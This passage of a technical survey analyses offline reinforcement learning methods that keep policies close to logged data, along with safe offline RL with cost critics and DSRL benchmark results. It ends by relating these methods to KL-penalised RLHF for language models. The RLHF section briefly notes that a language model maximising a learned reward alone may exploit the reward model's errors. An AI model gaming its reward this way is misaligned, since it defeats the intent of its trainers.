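Only λ = 0 gives the best action, but a small λ loses little value because Q is flat near its peak. Setting λ = 0.1 lowers the value by 0.07 and quadruples the chosen action's density under the data. The theorem proves that some value is lost, but not that the loss is large.

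The action also depends on the spread of the data, because the likelihood term pulls it less strongly towards broader data. With a variance of 1, which the paper used in its own test of this problem, the action settles at 2λ/(2 + λ).

### The same pull when the critic is wrong

Now suppose that the critic wrongly places the peak at (−2, −2), so that the best action lies between this false peak and the data. A policy that follows only the critic chooses (−2, −2), which has a true value of −8. With λ = 1, the pull towards the data exactly cancels the critic's error, and the policy chooses the best action, (0, 0).

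That cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers, but the protection is more general. Let the critic's error in locating the peak average zero, with variance *v* in each coordinate. The expected loss in true value per coordinate is then

$$\frac{4\lambda^2+v}{(1+\lambda)^2},$$

which is smallest at λ = v/4. The 4 is the squared distance, in each coordinate, between the centre of the data and the best action. A perfect critic needs no penalty. If the critic's typical error is 1, the best weight is 0.25, and if it is 2, the best weight is 1. For a given critic, data further from the best action call for a smaller weight. Both quantities are hard to estimate from a log, since someone who knew the best action would have no need of the critic.

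### Proximal action replacement

Proximal action replacement (PAR) keeps the cloning penalty but sometimes changes which action the policy imitates. In each logged state, the policy imitates either the logged action or the action that a slowly updated copy of the policy would take. PAR picks the one whose direction from the policy's current action agrees better with the critic's gradient. These replacements begin halfway through training, once the policy has learned to imitate the data.

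When the copy's action *â* becomes the target, PAR multiplies the cloning loss by

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|Q(s,\hat a)-V(s)|}{\tau\,\sigma(s)}\right).$$

Here V(s) estimates the average value of the logged actions, σ(s) estimates the spread of those values, and τ is a temperature. At τ = 0.5, an action whose estimated value differs from V(s) by σ(s) gets a weight of 0.14.

The table gives average scores before and after *Proximal Action Replacement* added the method to three existing algorithms. EDP is a diffusion-policy method.

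| Base algorithm | Walking (9) | Ant mazes (4) | Kitchen (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 75.3 → 87.7 | 0.2 → 2.0 | 0.0 → 20.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77.0 → 82.0 | 57.1 → 70.8 | 48.7 → 61.5 |
| EDP | 82.4 → 88.0 | 50.2 → 62.6 | 45.5 → 62.6 |

The change adds only 6–8% to TD3+BC's training time. Hopper accounts for 96.6 of the 112.2 points TD3+BC gained across the nine walking datasets, so the average gain comes mostly from one robot.

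PAR's ablation provides the best evidence that imitation also protects the policy. Without the weight *w*, TD3+BC with PAR averaged 74.3, slightly below plain TD3+BC. The medium and medium-replay totals still rose, but the medium-expert total fell from 298.8 to about 244, judging by the published averages. Half of the medium-expert data are expert demonstrations, and steering the policy away from logged actions there appears to have hurt performance.

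The weight is an odd safeguard because it depends on an action's estimated value rather than its density. An unlikely action keeps a weight near 1 if the critic rates it as average. A low weight also weakens imitation without restoring the logged action as the target, so the policy update in that state depends almost entirely on the critic's slope. The paper's guarantee for the replacement rule assumes that both targets are about equally far from the current action, but a target from a copy that closely trails the policy will usually be much nearer than the logged action. PAR's results are therefore more convincing than its explanation of them.

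PAR cannot attach to SPOT in the same way, because SPOT's actor loss contains no logged action to replace.

### Penalising the critic instead

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's estimates for unsupported actions, so the actor has less reason to choose them. In its usual form, for a list of discrete actions, it adds a penalty with weight β to the critic's loss:

$$L_Q(\phi)+\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q_\phi(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

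The first part of the penalty pushes down the highest values in each state, and the second pushes up the values of logged actions. If a table stores the values, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\frac{\rho(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big),\qquad \rho(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where *y* is the average ordinary target. An action whose share ρ is ten times its frequency in the data loses 4.5β. An action that never occurs in the data has no target to hold its value up, so in a table its value keeps falling. In a neural network, shared parameters limit the fall.

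In the robot arm example, the false value of 5 for flinging the cube would drop until the critic gave lowering the cube a higher value. The targets would also improve, because they use the same critic. With SPOT, the false value stays in the critic, so the likelihood term has to outweigh it in the actor's objective.

*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pessimism can be excessive, because a penalty on unsupported actions also lowers the value of good actions that are rare in the log. Because a network generalises, the reduction can spread to nearby actions that the data do support. Bellman backups then carry it to earlier states, which does the most harm in tasks that are long or have few rewards. If every target is 0.1 too low and γ = 0.99, the accumulated error approaches 10.

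The maze results fit this account. In Wu and colleagues' runs, CQL scored 16.4 and 3.2 on the two large-maze datasets, while SPOT scored 35.3 and 36.3. CQL's total for the six mazes was 218.0 in those runs but 317.4 in the ACPO comparison. Both totals are below SPOT's 359.6, but the large difference between them makes the size of SPOT's advantage uncertain.

Dong and colleagues pull the learned values towards those of the behaviour policy instead of pushing them all down. Their corrected backup is

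$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=(\mathcal{B}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)+\eta\,\big(Q^{\mu}(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}^\pi$ is the ordinary Bellman backup. The added term lowers values above $Q^\mu$ and raises values below it. It shrinks real improvements as well as overestimates. If the new policy's true value exceeds the behaviour policy's by the same amount everywhere, and γ = 0.99, the corrected critic keeps half of that difference at η = 0.01 and only 9% at η = 0.1.

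### When likely actions lead to unfamiliar states

A policy can take only common actions and still reach states outside the data. Suppose a vehicle's sideways position is the sum of its steering commands, and the logged commands vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 steps, the logged positions have a standard deviation of 2. A policy that always steers 0.16 to the right stays within one standard deviation of the mean command at every step, but after 100 steps the vehicle's position is 16, which is eight standard deviations from the mean logged position.

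The likelihood term scores each command separately, so a deviation of a given size gets the same penalty whether it is occasional or part of a steady bias. Random disturbances can also carry the policy to states outside the data, even if it copies the behaviour policy perfectly, and both the critic and the behaviour model have to extrapolate there. Park and colleagues' tests, described in the previous section, suggest that such states account for much of the remaining shortfall in performance.

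Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, score an action by the state it leads to. Their method, density-aware safety perception (DASP), favours policies with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\log d^{\mu}(s')\big],$$

where P gives the probabilities of the next state and $d^\mu$ is the density of states that the behaviour policy visits. In the vehicle example, this term would favour steering back towards the centre, because most logged positions are there.

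Both P and $d^\mu$ are unknown, so DASP trains a variational model to approximate them. One encoder compresses the next state into a hidden variable, a second encoder predicts that variable from the current state and action, and a decoder reconstructs the next state from it. Training penalises poor reconstructions, disagreement between the encoders, and departures from a standard normal distribution. The trained model can predict the next state and estimate how likely that state is under $d^\mu$.

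To simulate unfamiliar situations, the program adds random noise to logged states and uses the policy to choose an action in each one. It then predicts the next state, estimates that state's density and adds the weighted estimate to the actor's objective. A threshold limits this term because the density only needs to be high enough. Earlier correction methods tried to match the behaviour policy's next states, which restricts the learned policy more than necessary when several next states are safe.

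DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 walking datasets, compared with 78.8 for SPOT and 67.4 for CQL. On the six mazes it averaged 68.6, compared with 59.9 for SPOT and 36.3 for CQL. SCAS, an earlier state-correction method, averaged 68.5 on the mazes but only 76.3 on the walking datasets. The maze results support correcting states in general but offer little evidence that DASP's density score is a better way to do it.

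DASP's objective also contains no direct penalty on unlikely actions. If the model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action will lead to a familiar state, the likelihood term will favour that action. Logged states with random noise added may also differ considerably from the states a trained policy drifts into. Because DASP looks only one step ahead, it could favour a familiar next state from which every route leads out of the data.

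### Choosing the likelihood weight

Wu and colleagues chose λ by running trained policies in the simulator, trying fewer than ten values per task. They list this reliance on online trials as a limitation. Where trials are risky, relying on them removes much of the reason for training offline.

Tuning the likelihood weight in the environment can also inflate reported scores when researchers use the same trials to choose the weight and to report its score. If ten weights are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Fresh test runs of the selected policy remove this bias but require even more interaction with the environment.

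Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward and closeness to the data as two separate goals. A plain weighted sum of the two depends on the scale of the rewards, which is why SPOT divides Q by its average size. Their method, DiME, avoids the problem in another way. It first finds an improved policy $q_k$ for each goal and then trains one policy to imitate the mixture:

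$$\min_\theta\ \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_k(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k=1.$$

If each $q_k$ can differ from the current policy by at most a fixed KL divergence, multiplying the rewards by 100 doesn't change $q_k$, so the weights αₖ mean the same thing across tasks.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also give the policy its trade-off as an extra input and train it over a range of values. A user can then try several trade-offs without training a new policy for each, but choosing one may still require trials.

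A weighted sum can also miss the best action whatever the weight. In the earlier three-action example, with behaviour probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, no λ selected action 2, the best one, because the critic overvalued action 3. A density floor of 0.1 would exclude action 3 and then select action 2, which has the higher value of the other two.

ACPO sets λ automatically, but from an average floor. After each batch, it updates the weight by

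$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda-\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\theta}[\log\hat\mu(a\mid s)]-\log\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

so λ rises when the policy's average log-density is below the floor and falls when it is above. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization* proves that, for its ideal policy, the average log-density never falls as λ rises. The user no longer picks λ but has to pick ε, and a weight for the policy's entropy.

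A floor on log-density is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, because it can be compared with the log-density of the logged actions. For a normal distribution over six joint torques, the average log-density of the logged actions is 3 below the peak. A floor at that level would allow the policy to move all six torques one standard deviation from their means.

But because the floor applies to the average, a policy can take unlikely actions in some states if it takes likely ones in others. Suppose the three-action choice arises in many states, and the average log-likelihood must be at least log 0.1. Ignoring entropy, the policy with the highest estimated value takes action 3 in 46% of those states, though the behaviour policy took it only 1% of the time. It takes action 1 in the rest, never takes action 2, and meets the floor exactly.

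In ACPO's training runs, λ often rose at first and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to the critic becoming more accurate and so needing less restraint. That may be true, but the update doesn't measure the critic's accuracy. λ falls whenever the estimated average density is above the floor, which could also happen because the behaviour model assigns too high a density to the policy's actions. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adjusts the strength of its constraint during training, to avoid tuning it for each dataset.

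In ACPO's own experiments, its automatic weight did better than three fixed ones across six datasets with the same critic training. On NeoRL2, a benchmark of simulated industrial, medical and fusion-control tasks with delays, disturbances and limited data, ACPO's total score was 512.2, compared with 448.6 for TD3+BC, 435.0 for behaviour cloning and 426.2 for the logged data. These totals are averages over three seeds, and the lead over TD3+BC is about one and a half times the reported standard deviation. ACPO trains its policy by weighted imitation of logged actions, so the results support its rule for setting λ more than they support SPOT's gradient through the critic and the behaviour model.

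## Does staying close to the data make a policy safe?

SPOT and ACPO are designed to favour actions with high density under the behaviour policy. This density measures how often the behaviour policy took an action in a given state, not whether the action did any harm.

Suppose 95% of the drivers in a log take a bend at 80 km/h, and one in 500 of these passes ends in a crash. The other 5% slow to 50 km/h and never crash. The likelihood term is higher for the fast pass by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so at λ = 1 the slow pass needs a Q-value at least 2.9 higher to reverse the choice. If the reward measures only travel time, both terms are higher for the fast pass, even though it is more dangerous.

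Some papers nevertheless use "safe" to mean well covered by data. Jiang and colleagues, whose DASP method favours actions that lead to frequently visited states, describe a return to "in-distribution (safe) regions". Their objective contains no measure of harm, and in the bend example it would favour the states that follow a fast pass. Coverage does help indirectly, because a learned estimate of danger is more reliable for actions in the log, but coverage alone does not provide that estimate.

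### Costs, budgets and the cost critic

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 to each step, such as 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard. The policy has to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost within a budget *l*:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le l.$$

A second network, the cost critic, estimates the expected discounted cost after an action. It obeys the same Bellman equation as the reward critic, with cost in place of reward:

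$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

A limit on expected cost is a soft constraint. If a collision costs 100 and the budget is 1 per episode, a policy that collides in one episode out of a hundred stays within the budget, ignoring discounting. A hard constraint requires zero cost at every step, which rules out that collision. Limiting the expected cost of each step separately is still a soft constraint, because the average cost at a step can stay within its limit when harm is rare.

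Extrapolation error biases the cost critic in the opposite direction from the reward critic. A policy that minimises estimated cost favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. TD3 takes the lower of two estimates to limit overestimation of reward values, but doing the same with a cost critic would worsen that underestimation.

If the log records no harm, a critic can predict zero cost for every action, including those that would cause a crash, and still fit the data perfectly. Staying close to the data is then the main protection. A critic can learn what to avoid from a log that does record harm, but a policy that imitates that log will reproduce some of the harm.

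### What imitation costs on DSRL

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a counterpart to D4RL that records a cost as well as a reward for each transition. It has 38 tasks in three simulators. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which small robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards, and five walking or swimming robots have speed limits. According to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bullet-Safety-Gym adds drones and shorter episodes, and MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

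Papers report a normalised cost, roughly an episode's total cost divided by the limit, and count a policy as safe if it is below 1. Normalised reward runs from 0 for the lowest return in the dataset to 1 for the highest. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the standard limits as 10, 20 and 40 for MetaDrive and Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium.

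In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested plain behaviour cloning on 26 tasks with stricter cost limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. Cloning exceeded the limit on every task, and its cost averaged 6.05 times the limit in Safety-Gymnasium, 10.58 times in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 3.21 times in MetaDrive. These ratios are high partly because the limits are strict. In MetaDrive, the average cost was about 16 per episode, which would satisfy two of the three standard limits.

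The result depends on which data the policy clones. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that clones only the safe trajectories. An earlier version of the paper, *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, reports results for cloning all trajectories.

| Speed-limited robot | Cost, cloning all data | Cost, cloning safe data |
|---|---|---|
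| Ant | 4.36 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 0.71 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 1.50 |
| Walker2d | 5.38 | 0.08 |

Both columns come from policies that only stay close to their data, so the safety of such a policy depends mainly on what data it is given. Filtering the data does not remove all the danger. The policy that cloned safe trajectories still broke the limit on four of the 11 tasks, perhaps because small imitation errors took it into states that its data did not cover.

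### How DRCORL combines closeness with a cost limit

Guo and colleagues' method, Diffusion-Regularized Constrained Offline RL (DRCORL), combines a behaviour penalty with cost critics. It first fits a diffusion model to all the logged actions, including harmful ones. It then trains a simpler policy, a normal distribution that needs only one network evaluation per action, to imitate that model. It trains the reward critic with implicit Q-learning, and the cost critics with Bellman regression plus a term that raises the estimated cost of the policy's actions.

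The policy then trains on two objectives:

$$J_r=\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\mu),\qquad J_c=-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\mu).$$

If the policy's spread is fixed, the KL penalty amounts to SPOT's likelihood term, and the diffusion model's score supplies its slope. (The preprint's printed formula for the resulting gradients has the wrong sign on the score, and anyone who copied it would push the policy away from the data.)

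To decide which objective to follow, the program estimates the policy's cost with four critics and takes their mean plus two standard deviations. If the four estimates are 6, 8, 10 and 12, the mean is 9 but the cautious estimate is about 13.5, which exceeds a budget of 10. This guards against errors that make the estimates differ. However, all four critics learn from the same log, so their estimates can also be similar and wrong.

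| Cautious cost estimate | What the update does |
|---|---|
| More than 20% below the budget | increases $J_r$ |
| Within 20% of the budget | combines both gradients |
| More than 20% above the budget | increases $J_c$ |

The 20% margins shrink to zero during training. Guo and colleagues also describe a simpler rule that switches straight from one objective to the other.

The fully offline version estimates cost by averaging over randomly chosen logged states, which assumes that those states resemble the ones in which episodes begin. A single estimate sets the update for the whole policy, so very harmful actions in a few states may not raise the average enough to trigger a change. A hybrid version measures cost by running the current policy in the environment, which should be more accurate but means that training is no longer offline.

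The behaviour penalty still applies when the policy is over budget, and it can then keep the policy unsafe. Suppose the logged speeds at a bend have a mean of 20 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2, and each extra metre per second adds 1 to the estimated cost. At λ = 1, the update that increases J_c settles where the slopes of the cost and the behaviour penalty cancel, at 20 − 4 = 16 metres per second. If the bend is safe only below 12, more training will not make the policy safe unless the weight λ falls below 0.5.

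Guo and colleagues do lower the weight as training proceeds. In the notation used here, the schedule that earned the most reward in their comparison was λ = 100/√t, where *t* counts training passes.

### When the reward and cost gradients conflict

Near the budget, the program compares the gradient of J_r, written g_r, with the gradient of J_c, written g_c. If the angle between them is under 90°, it averages them. Otherwise it first removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

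$$g_r^+=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c,\qquad g_c^+=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,\qquad g=\tfrac12\big(g_r^++g_c^+\big).$$

Take a policy with two parameters, a reward gradient of (1, 0) and a cost-reducing gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and the angle between them is 135°, so they conflict. Then

$$g_r^+=(1,0)+\tfrac12(-1,1)=(0.5,\,0.5),\qquad g_c^+=(-1,1)+(1,0)=(0,\,1),$$

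and the combined step is (0.25, 0.75). Its dot product with the reward gradient is 0.25 and with the cost-reducing gradient 0.5. Both are positive, so to first order a small step raises reward and lowers cost. Plain averaging would give (0, 0.5), which lowers cost just as fast but leaves reward unchanged.

That conclusion holds only if both critics are accurate. If the true cost-reducing gradient were (−1, −1), the same step of (0.25, 0.75) would raise the cost, and the error might not be detectable from the log. The gradients also include the behaviour penalty, so when λ is above zero, the guarantee applies to the penalised objectives and not to reward and cost themselves.

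The rule also makes slower progress as the two gradients become more opposed. J_r improves at a rate of ½‖g_r‖² sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. At 170° this rate is 3% of its value at 90°, and at 180° both projected gradients vanish and the policy stops changing. The policy can stop while slightly over budget if the margin has not yet shrunk.

### DRCORL's results

The newer results cover 11 DSRL tasks and eight other methods. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method stayed within the limit and its average reward over all 11. BCQ-Lagrangian adds an adjustable cost penalty to BCQ. CAPS and CCAC are recent safe offline methods, and constraints-penalised Q-learning is described below.

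| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| DRCORL | 11 | 0.81 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | 7 | 0.60 |
| CAPS | 7 | 0.54 |
| CCAC | 5 | 0.68 |
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | 5 | 0.34 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 2 | 0.66 |

BCQ-Lagrangian only selects actions close to those its behaviour model generates, but it still exceeded the limit on nine tasks, once by a factor of 64.

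DRCORL's advantage is in navigation. On the seven tasks without speed-limited walking robots, it earned more reward than any other method that stayed within the cost limit. On each of the four walking tasks, at least one of those methods earned at least as much as DRCORL, and on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, simply cloning the safe trajectories did so. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, Guo and colleagues set the cost limit to 10, 20 and 30, and DRCORL stayed within all three.

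These scores don't show how much of the safety comes from the behaviour penalty. The preprint's ablations vary the cost limit and the schedule for λ, but neither removes the penalty. The cost critics and the switching rule might account for most of the result.

### A bound that exceeds the worst possible outcome

Guo and colleagues support the penalty with a theorem. Suppose the KL divergence between the trained policy and the behaviour policy is at most ε in every state, in both directions, and no single step costs more than $c_{\max}$. Then

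$$V_c^\pi\le V_c^\mu+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma A)\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where V_c is a policy's expected discounted cost. A is the largest amount, over all states, by which taking one action from the behaviour policy would raise the trained policy's expected cost. The paper concludes that a policy close to the behaviour policy will at least match its safety.

Consider a divergence of only 0.01, with γ = 0.99 and A = 0. The allowed increase is

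$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}}{0.0001}\,c_{\max}\approx 1{,}414\,c_{\max}.$$

But a policy that incurred the maximum cost at every step would have a total discounted cost of only 100 $c_{\max}$, so the theorem, though true, rules nothing out at these values. For the allowed increase to fall below 100 $c_{\max}$, the divergence would have to be under 0.00005 in every state. If both policies are normal distributions with the same spread, their means could then differ by at most 1% of a standard deviation, which leaves almost no room to improve on the data.

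A tighter proof would not establish the general claim, because small departures from the data add up. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change, and even a small increase in the probability of a fatal action can make disaster much more likely over many steps. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a fatal action with probability 0.0001 at each step, which gives it a 1% chance of disaster over 100 steps. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.01 at each step could take that action with probability 0.0038, which would raise the chance of disaster to 31%.

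The bound also starts from the behaviour policy's cost, so if that policy exceeds the budget sixfold, a learned policy that matches it perfectly will too. The theorem also requires the learned policy to be close to the behaviour policy in every state, while training penalises only the average divergence over logged states.

The paper's second theorem is that, with enough training and data, the method approaches the best reward and meets the budget up to an error that depends on the critics. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, data diverse enough to evaluate policies accurately, and a final policy that is a weighted mixture of those seen in training. The theorem therefore supports the rule for switching between reward and cost when the critics are good. Because the proof drops the KL term for simplicity, the theorem provides no evidence that staying close to the data makes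 a policy safe.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) points out that a limit on divergence from the data can be incompatible with a limit on cost. If the data contain both safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that matches them closely will sometimes behave unsafely too. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data, one harmless and one with a cost of 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1. The policy can then take the harmful action at most 10% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 from the data. With a divergence limit of 0.01, it would take the harmful action at least 43% of the time.

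Training only on the safe half would satisfy both limits, but Xu and colleagues argue that it throws away high-reward transitions, some of which a better policy could combine with safe ones. Their alternative, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), drops the divergence limit and raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions instead. The cost critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_c-\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

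where $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q_c$ is the ordinary target and ν supplies out-of-distribution actions. To find those, the program samples actions from the policy and passes them through the encoder of a conditional VAE trained on the log. It treats an action as unfamiliar if the encoder's output lies too far from a standard normal distribution.

The reward critic then ignores the future value of any next action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget:

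$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a')\le l\big]\,Q_r(s',a').$$

The actor's objective applies the same filter. Replacing an action's value with zero penalises it only if rewards are never negative, as the paper assumes. In a task where every step earns −1, zero would be the highest value available, and the filter would favour the actions it was meant to exclude.

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking robots with a limit on motor torque. Half of each dataset came from a policy trained to stay within the limit and half from one that was not constrained by it. CPQ stayed within the limit and achieved higher reward than versions of BCQ and BEAR with adjustable torque penalties. The VAE sometimes flagged actions that were well supported by the data, so CPQ used less torque than the limit allowed.

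That tendency looks much worse on a wider set of tasks. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, CPQ stayed within the limit on 13 of 26 tasks, but its normalised reward was zero or negative on 12 of those 13, including all nine driving tasks. It went over the limit on the other 13, in one case by a factor of 40. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous, and the driving results suggest that this can leave a policy with few useful actions. The violations elsewhere suggest that it also misses danger in familiar actions, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

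### Keeping to states from which safety is possible

Zheng and colleagues' own method, FISOR, aims for zero violations at every step. It relies on a function h(s) that is positive when a state breaks the constraint, and it learns the worst violation that the best possible policy would still meet from each state onwards:

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\ \max_{t\ge0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

A state is feasible if this value is zero or less. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the state is feasible. At 20 metres, the car has not hit anything and its cost so far is zero, but no action can prevent the crash.

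FISOR estimates this value with a reversed form of implicit Q-learning, which leans towards the lowest logged values instead of the highest. The ideal policy is then the behaviour policy multiplied by a weight:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\times\begin{cases}e^{\alpha_1A_r(s,a)}\ \text{if}\ Q_h(s,a)\le0,\ \text{otherwise}\ 0 & \text{(feasible state)}\\[2pt] e^{-\alpha_2A_h(s,a)} & \text{(infeasible state)}\end{cases}$$

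Here A_r and A_h measure how far an action exceeds the state's value in reward and in violation, and α₁ and α₂ set how sharply the weights respond to them. In a feasible state, the weights increase with reward among actions that keep the policy feasible. In an infeasible state, they depend only on violation and are larger for actions that reduce it. A diffusion model learns the weighted distribution, and at test time the program draws 16 actions from it and takes the one with the lowest estimated violation.

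This approach uses the log only to determine which actions are available, a narrower role than the data has in DRCORL. It uses the learned violation to determine which of those actions are safe, so an action that leads out of the feasible region gets a weight of zero however often it appears in the log.

FISOR stayed within the cost limit on all 26 tasks using the same settings, and its cost averaged 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25 times the limit in the three simulators. The method trains for zero violations, but the measured cost was zero on only seven tasks. Estimation error can keep the policy from achieving that aim.

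In Zheng and colleagues' ablations on six navigation tasks, the full method's cost averaged 0.53 times the limit. Removing the objective for infeasible states raised it to 4.09, so a policy evidently needs to learn how to recover from such states. Replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian policy gave an average of 2.27, which fits the earlier finding that simple policies merge separate groups of actions.

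Guo and colleagues' 11-task table does not include FISOR. On the five tasks that appear in both papers, both methods stayed within the limit every time, and DRCORL's reward averaged 0.89 against 0.61 for FISOR. This comparison is rough because the papers report different results even for the same baselines. On one car-navigation task, CPQ's reward is 0.68 in one paper and 0.33 in the other.

Newer work still models cost separately from closeness to the data. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a sequence model to imitate trajectories and add a penalty from learned reward and cost critics. They report better results than strong baselines across all 38 DSRL tasks and say the policy adapts to new cost limits without retraining. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion For Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses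 the reward gradient only to refine trajectories and handles the cost limit separately.

### The evidence comes from simulators

Every result in this section comes from simulation, including the driving tasks, which run in MetaDrive. The medical tasks in the NeoRL2 benchmark, on which ACPO did well, are also simulated. Siegel and colleagues' result on a physical robot arm is about how fast it learned, not whether it avoided harm. None of these results supports a claim about safety on real roads, in hospitals or around physical robots.

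A simulator makes the cost critic easier to train because it records the exact cost of every step. In a real driving log, collisions are easy to label but near misses are not, and a critic trained only on collisions has few examples to learn from. In medical records, if doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients and the log omits how sick they were, the drug will appear to cause deaths even when it helps prevent them. A cost critic would then steer the policy away from the drug.

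Simulated tests also run too few episodes to detect rare catastrophes. Zheng and colleagues average each score over 60 episodes, 20 for each of three seeds. A policy that causes a catastrophe in 1% of episodes has a 55% chance of completing 60 episodes without one. Observing no catastrophes in 60 episodes would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 5%.

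## Does the same penalty restrain language models?

Developers often train language models with the kind of penalty that keeps an offline robot policy near its data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

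where *x* is a prompt and *y* a response. The terms correspond to those of offline reinforcement learning as follows:

| Offline control | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt, plus any text written so far |
| Action | Response, or its next token |
| Behaviour policy | Reference model, usually a copy from before this training |
| Critic | Learned reward model, or a critic |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reward normally comes at the end of the response, while each token has its own penalty, the log-ratio of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. These penalties add up, so if each of 200 tokens is 5% more probable under the policy than under the reference, the log-ratio for the whole response is about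 9.8.

A language model gives an exact probability for any response, so measuring closeness to the reference model requires no separate behaviour model. A reward model that scores whole responses also avoids bootstrapping, so its errors do not spread through Bellman backups. But it still has to extrapolate to responses unlike those that people compared.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, which makes the optimal policy a posterior.

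### Chatbots trained from logged conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots entirely offline. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. An action was a word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The reward combined signs of enjoyment in the user's messages, such as positive sentiment, length and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. Their policy maximises

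$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \frac{r_t}{c}+\log p(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where *p* is a pre-trained dialogue model. The second term is the likelihood term and the third supplies entropy, which helps to prevent the bot from repeating a few stock replies. Dividing the reward by *c* has the same effect as setting λ = c.

The log was small, so Jaques and colleagues used a model pre-trained on larger collections of text instead of fitting one to the log. The penalty therefore favours realistic language, which may differ from the logged replies.

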